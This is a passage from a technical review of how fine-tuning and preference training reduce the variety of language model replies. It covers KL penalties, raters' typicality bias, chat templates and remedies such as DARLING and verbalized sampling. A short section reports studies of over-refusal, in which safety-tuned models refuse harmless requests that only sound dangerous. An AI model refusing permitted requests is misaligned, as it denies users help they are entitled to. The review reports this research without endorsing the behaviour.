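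To see how lopsided starting models are in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to each prompt from small Llama 2 and OPT models. The starting model usually gave one reply a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every added word. A long menu and a short one can have very different probabilities even if the model is equally likely to suggest lamb or fish. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that length is part of the explanation.

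Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability across replies. In theory, the model's choices then match the raters' split exactly. The version they tested keeps the ordinary penalty for text that is very unlikely under the starting model, because otherwise the output becomes unnatural. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences, compared on pairs of replies, by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT. But its outputs were less varied overall, with lower entropy than those of ordinary RLHF in every setting they tried. For Llama 2 at $\lambda = 1$, the replies also grew from 108 tokens to about 250.

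### Why common replies can grow faster during training

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested tied rewards by training a small Qwen model to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts that tied rewards will preserve the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so this is more narrowing than it predicts, unless the starting model almost never wrote 2.

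Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation. Their argument concerns how training proceeds, not where it ends. They imagine a model that chooses directly between possible outcomes and learns by small steps that increase its average reward. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

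$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each update multiplies an outcome's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) by its current probability, so common outcomes grow faster than equally good rare ones. Suppose the assistant answers immediately 60% of the time, asks a question first 30% of the time and gives useless replies 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both good replies have an advantage of 0.1. The update is 0.06 for answering and 0.03 for asking. Answering then becomes more common relative to asking, so its next update is more than twice as large as the one for asking.

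Sinha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty makes no difference to the equation. As the useless replies disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages approach zero and the drift slows. Adding a penalty also changes what training maximises, and the penalised optimum keeps equally rewarded replies in their starting ratio. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the penalty opposes and softens the pressure towards collapse. Their argument is most relevant to training with little or no KL penalty. The teams that have dropped the penalty for reasoning models rely heavily on checkable rewards, so any collapse there would not be an effect of preference training.

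Their clearest experiment uses a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. They trained a model on it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The model found both endpoints early on, but by the end it went to the 35-route endpoint nearly every time, despite a bonus for exploring. Something similar could happen in text if one kind of reply can take many more forms than another. For example, a menu can be written in far more ways than a question about how many people are coming.

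Their fix divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appeared among the attempts, which cancels the advantage of being common. On three kinds of puzzle with many correct answers, language models trained this way found 44% of the answers instead of 16%, 90% instead of 32%, and 61% instead of 10%. The results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret, because the standard method seems to have done unusually badly on one task. It found about one sufficiently good molecule, while the new method found 1,478. When GX-Chen and colleagues used the same standard method with a reward function of the same name, it found a hundred such molecules after about 1,400 evaluations.

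This fix would be hard to apply to preference training. In theory it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so a reply with half the reward of another appears half as often. But preference rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, yet would make good and bad replies almost equally common.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

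Some researchers include the KL penalty to protect variety, while others blame it for reducing variety. Removing it would not help on its own. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximising reward alone leads the model to put all its probability on the single best reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents this collapse, because the optimum gives a positive probability to every reply that the starting model could have produced. That is mathematically correct, but a positive probability can be so small, such as one in $10^{43}$, that no user will ever see the reply.

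A real network may also be unable to reproduce the ideal spread of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where every answer is either valid or invalid. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a slight gain in the share of valid answers outweighs any loss of closeness to that model. The paper therefore makes the qualitative prediction that, if the network can't reach the varied ideal, training will favour a narrow model whose answers are nearly always valid.

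The two positions are easier to reconcile once the penalty is split into its parts:

$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda H(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first part rewards entropy, or variety in the replies, and the second rewards replies that are likely under the starting model. A developer who lowers $\lambda$ so that the model can move away from its starting habits also lowers the reward for variety.

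*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the two parts separate weights, with $\alpha$ for the entropy term and $\lambda$ for the other. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\lambda/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

In the two-reply example with $\lambda = 0.02$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the favoured reply's share from 99.3% to 73%. The paper calls this method Soft Preference Learning and compares it with DPO on a chat version of the Mistral 7B model. Raising a DPO model's temperature is a common way to get more varied output, but it soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations of quality and variety measures. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%, although ordinary DPO was best on easy and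 medium problems. Quality still fell when $\alpha$ was large, so the setting that matches the raters' split in theory was not the best in practice.

### Rewarding variety as well as quality

Another option is to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good replies that the starting model rarely gives. Their method, MARA, picks one high-scoring reply $z$ that the starting model finds likely, and gives every reply above a quality threshold the reward

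$$r(x,z) + \lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the optimum, all replies above the threshold are equally likely. Suppose the starting model answers 99 times for every time it asks a question, and both replies are above the threshold. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the question then gets an extra reward of 0.46, just enough to make the two equally likely. In the number task, many runs with MARA wrote 1 and 2 about equally often.

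The results for chat were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user prompts, using a reward model, and then counted how many distinct kinds of reply it gave to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 for the starting model, 3.96 after ordinary GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the form of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA didn't restore the embedding distance that ordinary training had lost. But ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct kinds of reply, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that severe narrowing is unavoidable in chat.

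*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger narrowing. Its method, DARLING, has the model write eight replies to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each reply's quality score by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning. If seven replies suggest a menu with lamb and the eighth a vegetarian one, the vegetarian reply keeps its full score and each lamb reply keeps a seventh of its score. Li and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO on Llama models that had already been through post-training, using a preference-based reward model for both.

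| Model | Training | Win rate on chat prompts | Distinct replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the view. Optimising a preference score sharply narrowed the smaller model, but a different reward avoided the narrowing and also improved quality. The variety scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements that underlie the benchmark's count of distinct replies. The win rates don't have that problem, because they are based on judgements by a separate model, GPT-4o.

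One of their examples also shows why variety is not the same as flexibility. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, the model suggests Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, but it follows every suggestion with an explanation the user had asked it to leave out.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a training method that rewards variety only in replies that pass a quality threshold set separately for each prompt. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, and a reply earns a higher reward if it differs from the most similar reply given under another role. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without visible reasoning, MoDA raised average embedding distance on ideation and writing tasks from 0.16 to 0.42, and average accuracy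 on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%. DARLING, retrained on the same model for comparison with two different sets of training prompts, reached distances of 0.23 and 0.31, with accuracy of 62.7% and 57.9%. Rewarding variety alone made the replies even more varied, but accuracy fell sharply under the numbered roles, so the threshold seems to matter.

MoDA produces varied replies only if someone supplies the role numbers. Without them, the model is meant to behave in its standard way, so a person planning one dinner would see no benefit unless the application gathered several replies in the background. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which instead trains the model to aim for a mix of perspectives in proportions the developer has chosen.

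The tests of Soft Preference Learning, MARA, DARLING and MoDA scored replies to set prompts, not conversations with people, so it isn't obvious that their gains would carry over to conversation. The optimum formula applies separately to each prompt $x$, which in a chat includes everything said so far. A model could therefore give almost the same reply every time at each point in a conversation and still change that reply correctly when the user says that four people are coming, provided the reward model scores the right reply highest in each case. A variety reward, by contrast, gives a clarifying question extra credit when the other replies in the batch don't ask one, whether or not the assistant needs the information.

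## The view that training data does most of the narrowing

Preference training comes late in an assistant's development, so people can blame it for habits that the model picked up earlier. Before this stage, the model has usually learned to imitate thousands or even millions of example replies. If the example replies to dinner requests all go straight to a menu, the model will learn to do that too. Raters may then make things worse by favouring familiar text. The markers that chat software places around each message may also push the model back towards its examples. On this view, preference training would do much less harm if developers started with a more varied model and used less biased judgements.

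Narrow examples remove variety before preference training starts, whereas biased raters cause preference training itself to remove it. Better judgements would prevent the second kind of loss.

### Models copy the variety of their examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each example reply. The loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to a reply in the data, so training pushes the model to cover the whole range of replies it is shown. If those replies resemble each other, training pushes the model to produce more like them.

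In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in stories. They had a language model label each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes, and measured the entropy of the labels. The more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more SFT examples reduced the variety further. In the released Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. Those assistants had also been through preference training, so SFT may not be the only reason.

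Their remedy also tests the explanation. They pretrained models on documents that began with short notes on topic and content. SFT then trained the models to write a reply that fitted a given note, but not to choose the note. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. Much of the loss of variety from ordinary SFT therefore seems to come from teaching a model which subjects to choose.

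If models copy the variety of their examples, then varied examples should restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with a collision ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{chance that two of the model's replies match}}{\text{chance that two people's replies match}}.$$

Suppose 90% of people would serve lamb at an anniversary dinner and 10% would serve fish. Two randomly chosen people would make the same choice 82% of the time. A model that always chooses lamb makes the same choice 100% of the time, so the ratio of its match rate to the human rate is 1.22, and it is too uniform. A model that chooses lamb 60% of the time and fish 40% of the time has a match rate of 52% and a ratio of 0.63, so it is too varied (over-dispersed).

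Both errors occurred in practice. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the ratio used structural similarity instead of exact matches, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. The paper also proves a limit on the error. If $C$ is the chance of a match, $p$ the human distribution and $q$ the model's, then

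$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If a model's KL divergence from the human distribution is at most 0.01, its estimate of the chance of a match is therefore off by at most 0.1. So SFT does not inherently narrow a model if the data contain the variety developers want. Chat datasets seldom contain that variety, because they often give one reply to each prompt and draw on a few sources.

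Training on human examples doesn't always fix the narrowing, though. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that training on teaching feedback written by people, with both SFT and DPO, did little in most cases to widen the range of teaching approaches. SFT on essay feedback did widen it, but the model then overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on. Its vocabulary also became more repetitive.

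### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on when variety disappears. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all trained from one base model by three different routes. The 15 test tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

The Think models reason before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model and skipped the other stages.

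The table gives the average embedding distance between replies, as a share of the base model's.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO only another 4%. In the Instruct line, variety was 38% below the base model's after SFT, and DPO removed another 23%. But Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, so it actually raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The same method narrowed the model with one set of examples and widened it with another, which strongly supports the view that examples matter. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may simply come from retraining a collapsed model.

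DPO's small effect in the Think line doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because SFT had left little variety to remove. When a model's replies are already much alike, the preferred and rejected replies both lie close to its usual answer, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO then has little effect. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 37% of the remaining variety. The two lines also used different preference pairs, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Because the examples and starting points differed too, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work.

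The RL-Zero models kept their variety, but their training changed their behaviour so little that it could hardly have narrowed them much. They got 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems right, about the same as the base model's 56%, while the finished Think and Instruct models scored 93% and 80%. RL-Zero's stories were also no better than the base model's. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same mathematics problems.

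Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, and its preference pairs for DPO were largely synthetic. The study therefore doesn't test RLHF in the original sense, where a model learns from a reward model fitted to human judgements.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of whether replies follow precise instructions. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and less than 10% for another. The Think line lost the most variety, 78% and 79%, on contested questions, which can't be marked right or wrong, and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

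### Raters' taste for familiar text

Narrow examples can't be the whole explanation if raters also push models towards conventional replies. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting pattern in preference data "typicality bias" and argue that it would narrow models even with a perfect reward model and training algorithm.

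Their argument adds one term to the reward. Write $u$ for a reply's real quality and $\alpha$ for the strength of the raters' bias, and measure how typical the reply is by its log probability under the starting model. The reward is then

$$r = u + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\lambda}$. With this reward, that factor splits into $e^{u/\lambda}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\lambda$. Combining the two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

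$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}\,e^{u/\lambda}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the starting model suggests lamb 60% of the time and an equally good fish menu 40% of the time. Without typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the split stays at 60/40. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, then $\gamma = 3$. The odds become $0.6^3$ to $0.4^3$, or 0.216 to 0.064, so the model suggests lamb 77% of the time and fish 23%. At $\gamma = 10$, it suggests lamb 98% of the time. A weaker KL penalty makes $\gamma$ larger, so the amount of narrowing depends on both the biased data and the RLHF objective.

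Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real judgements, using 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than a reply one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

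The 0.57 estimate can't go directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues based it on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. For two replies of 300 tokens each, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.002, which gives a $\gamma$ of only 1.02 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Even a $\gamma$ this close to 1 can matter, because the total log probabilities of long texts differ a great deal, but the estimates don't show that real training reaches $\gamma = 3$. The more typical of two equally correct replies may also have been clearer, in which case raters were right to prefer it.

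Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets. The preferred reply was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so this is weaker evidence about people's preferences.

Reward models may then exaggerate whatever bias the data contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues that standard RLHF magnifies small quirks in preference data, and proposes adding pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature is labeled as worse. This doesn't always happen, however. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from two families judge pairs of stories at each stage of training. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage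 point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

### Lighthouses and the limits of the data explanation

When asked for a story, assistants often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using bare requests such as "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

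The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the 11 words. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or about 3.9%, contained any of them. The share was 3.0% in the SFT stories, 8.0% in the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning stories. "Elias" was 46 times as common in the generated stories as in the post-training stories.

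Simple copying can't easily explain this, so something in training must have favoured a small group of stories. Typicality bias is one possible cause. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another, that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories. But the 3.8% figure may understate how much the model could have learned by copying. Much of the post-training fiction was fan fiction or otherwise quite specific, and the lighthouse stories were concentrated among the generic ones. They could therefore make up a much larger share of the replies to requests that simply asked for a story.

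### Getting the variety back by asking for it

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A narrowed model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to this request contains a range of jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests.

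It also helped in simulated conversations, where a model played someone being asked to donate to charity. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people, and the characters sometimes resisted or changed their minds.

Most of the benefit may come from asking for several replies at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Stating probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as or slightly worse than asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 87.2% for a version of verbalized sampling.

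The method can work against a specific habit. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories with blanks for the characters' names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. The chance that two characters shared a name fell by 89% on average. Banning the overused names worked less well because the models began to overuse others.

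These results suggest that much of a base model's variety remains after post-training, even if the assistant doesn't show it by default. Recovery is usually incomplete, however. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

### Which stage narrows most

Some researchers attribute most of the loss to DPO rather than SFT. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested Zephyr, a chat model built on the Mistral 7B base model, after each stage. Liu sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concluded that DPO, not SFT, was the cause.

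Other studies of successive stages don't support such a clean division. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, and Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable Zephyr's stories were to a model from another family. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. They measured how unevenly each continuation moved between topics, because human writers alternate between staying on a subject and jumping to a new one.

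| Study | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Questions with all ten answers in one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Liu | Average number of groups in ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Liu | Average token entropy | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Embedding distance between poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Another model's surprise per token | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
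| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Unevenness of topic changes, relative to human writing | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% |

In Liu's figures, the amount of narrowing at each stage depends on the measure. The first row counts only questions where variety has disappeared, so a model that went from ten groups of answers to five during SFT, and then to one during DPO, would show no change at SFT. But the average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini, who also tested Zephyr, found that the whole increase in predictability came at SFT. But when they used Zephyr's final version to measure familiarity, its stories became more familiar at SFT and again at DPO.

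How much a model narrows also depends on the task. Tulu 3's poems lost about three-quarters of their variety by the end of DPO. But when Liu asked a smaller, fully post-trained Tulu 3 model factual questions, the answers all fell into one group for only 0.5% of the questions.

Comparing losses in percentage points also makes the first stage look more responsible, because it has the most variety to remove. SFT reduced the poems' variety by 24.6 points and DPO by 10, but each stage roughly halved the variety it started with. The step from the base model to SFT often also includes a change of format. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of a story, while the later versions received an instruction in a chat template. They warn that this step combines the effects of training and format.

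SFT often reduces variety at least as much as DPO does, but DPO can remove much of the variety that remains after SFT. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries much less varied than SFT did, so training with a reward model can also reduce variety substantially.

### Chat templates and over-refusal

Chat software places the user's words in a template, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins, before sending them to the model. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with the bare instruction for five tuned models on nine tasks. The bare instruction gave more varied replies in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average embedding distance between completions of short stories rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. Even plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced variety.

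Preference training isn't necessary for this effect. One of the five models was a version of Tulu 3 trained with SFT only, and its distance on the same task rose from 0.39 with the template to 0.56 without it. The template's markers appear to cue habits learned during fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues found lower token entropy with the template, especially early in a reply, before its direction is set.

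Removing the template lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, but raised accuracy on a programming test from 16% to 30%. Fine-tuning the model without a template avoided the loss in mathematics. It also increased variety on question-answering tasks, but only slightly on two of the three story tasks.

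Other format changes make less difference. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which restored almost no variety. They concluded that the narrowing was in the model's weights and not caused by the reasoning. Both results can be true, since a template may trigger narrow behaviour stored in the weights.

People also often blamed RLHF for over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested models on safe questions that sounded dangerous. Llama 2 refused many of them, but far fewer without its system prompt, a standing instruction that stressed safety. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) produced over-refusal with SFT alone. A few hundred safety examples made the models much safer, but too many led them to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. RLHF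 may still have contributed to Llama 2's over-refusal, because Meta had trained it with a reward model for safety and it continued to refuse some safe requests without the system prompt.

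## The view that narrowing is mostly useful and rarely excessive

A base model asked for an anniversary menu might write a menu, more questions about anniversaries, or a paragraph from a restaurant review. Training that removes the last two makes replies less varied and more useful. On this view, most of the variety that models lose is of this kind, and only variety among good replies is worth protecting. A predictable default also suits people who want one good answer.

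### The case for a narrow default

A narrow default can be the best choice when the assistant knows nothing about the user. Suppose 80% of people would prefer lamb for dinner and 20% would prefer fish. An assistant that always suggests lamb pleases 80% of its users, while one that matches the population by suggesting lamb 80% of the time and fish 20% of the time pleases only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Predictable replies are also useful because developers can check them before release, and two patients who ask the same question about a medicine get the same advice.

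The narrow default always disadvantages the same people, because fish-eaters never get the menu they want at the first attempt. An assistant that asked "Lamb or fish?" could please everyone, but it would need one more turn. So the argument supports a narrow default over random variation, but not over asking.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that narrowing removes little of value. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the disputed questions, the average word overlap between replies to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, which confirms the usual finding of narrowing. But the chat model's replies were about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness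 at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

Lake and colleagues argue that the chat model puts into one long reply what the base model spread over several. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of variety. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do within a single reply. It has distributional pluralism if its answers, taken together, match the spread of views in a population. Lake and colleagues think training trades distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism.

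To check whether the chat model had lost anything useful, they compared its reply to each question with five base-model replies. Anything in the base-model replies that the chat reply left out was usually unhelpful. However, five samples would miss most rare replies, and GPT-4 judged what was helpful. The result may also not extend beyond questions and advice, since one reply can hold both sides of an argument but not five different short stories. In a conversation, setting out every option at once can also replace finding out which one the user wants.

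Some narrowing may come with acting as an assistant. When Lake and colleagues put three example exchanges in the base model's prompt, without training it, its helpfulness on the disputed questions rose to 4.00 and the overlap between its replies rose to 0.23.

### What RLHF gained and lost in an early controlled comparison

Kirk and colleagues measured both the benefits of RLHF and the loss of variety. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction-following, they took existing SFT and RLHF models with the same base and tested them on two unfamiliar sets of instructions, the harder of which required several steps in sequence. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

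RLHF beat SFT on every test set. Both did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts, so RLHF was no more robust to that change. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's. This is a substantial benefit, because people often ask chatbots for things that the training data didn't cover.

Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models of five sizes to summarise text. These models provide the clearest evidence that RLHF reduced variety more among summaries of the same prompt than between summaries of different prompts. The table gives the embedding distance between summaries for the smallest and largest models.

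| Model size | Summaries compared | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Same post | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 125 million | Different posts | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | Same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 6.7 billion | Different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, Kirk and colleagues' largest model gave nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. That is close to ideal for a summariser. They say that variety matters less for summaries than for chatbots, so their clearest evidence of narrowing comes from a task where narrowing does little harm. They suggest that SFT may be better for stories.

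Two of Kirk and colleagues' other results fit this view less well. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes sixteen replies and a reward model picks one. This produced better summaries than RLHF and kept about as much variety across posts as SFT, so good summaries didn't require losing that variety. They didn't report the method's variety within prompts, and it takes much more compute to run. They also tried KL penalties with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1. Stronger penalties generally made the summaries worse and less varied within prompts, so developers couldn't simply restore variety by raising the penalty.

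Later studies have examined what kind of variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues found that in Olmo 3, wrong answers made up less than a fifth of the lost variety on one task and more than nine-tenths on another.

### Counting only acceptable replies

Shypula and colleagues score a model by dividing its number of distinct, acceptable replies by its total number of replies. In an invented example, two models each write 32 programs for the same open-ended task.

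| | SFT model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 32 | 32 |
| Acceptable programs | 12 | 24 |
| Distinct acceptable programs | 9 | 12 |
| Distinct share of acceptable programs | 75% | 50% |
| Distinct acceptable share of all programs | 28% | 38% |

The score in the last row is the share of programs that are acceptable multiplied by the share of those that are distinct. The preference-trained model repeats itself more, but it gives the user three more programs to choose from because twice as many of its programs are acceptable.

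Shypula and colleagues found this pattern on 108 programming tasks. Preference-trained models scored higher than base models and, taken together, higher than SFT models. But among working programs alone, the preference-trained models' output was more repetitive than the SFT models'.

The advantage over SFT is less certain than the advantage over base models. The gain from SFT to DPO was not statistically significant. The gain from SFT to reinforcement learning was large, but those comparisons used Tulu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning came after DPO and used checkable rewards, so we can't attribute that gain to preference training alone.

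For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues' summary statistics also show a clear gain over SFT in quality-adjusted variety, but the individual scores in their appendix are mixed. DPO versions scored higher than SFT versions of the same model in six of twelve comparisons and lower in the other six. Reinforcement learning versions scored higher than SFT versions in four of nine comparisons and lower in five. When the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote stories without examples in its prompt, average quality rose from 68 after SFT to 92 after reinforcement learning, but quality-adjusted variety fell from 22.8 to 16.0. Meta's chat models scored lower than their base models in ten of twelve comparisons. Better quality didn't reliably make up for narrowing in stories, where users have more reason to want variety than in summaries.

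### Six methods compared

If making a better assistant requires narrowing, it helps to know what each method improves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the EACL conference, compared six methods on LLaMA 7B. The last column shows how often each model wrongly answered harmful requests from an unfamiliar test set.

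| Method | How it works | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates example replies | 91% |
| Best-of-n | Picks the best of 16 SFT replies with a reward model | 74% |
| PPO | Uses the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF | 2% |
| DPO | Trains directly on preferred and rejected replies | 2% |
| KTO | Trains on single replies labelled good or bad | 34% |
| ORPO | Adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model | 46% |

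The gap between SFT and the other methods is partly due to training data, because the SFT model was not trained on the safety examples that Janiak and colleagues used for the rest. The differences among PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO are more informative, although the settings also varied.

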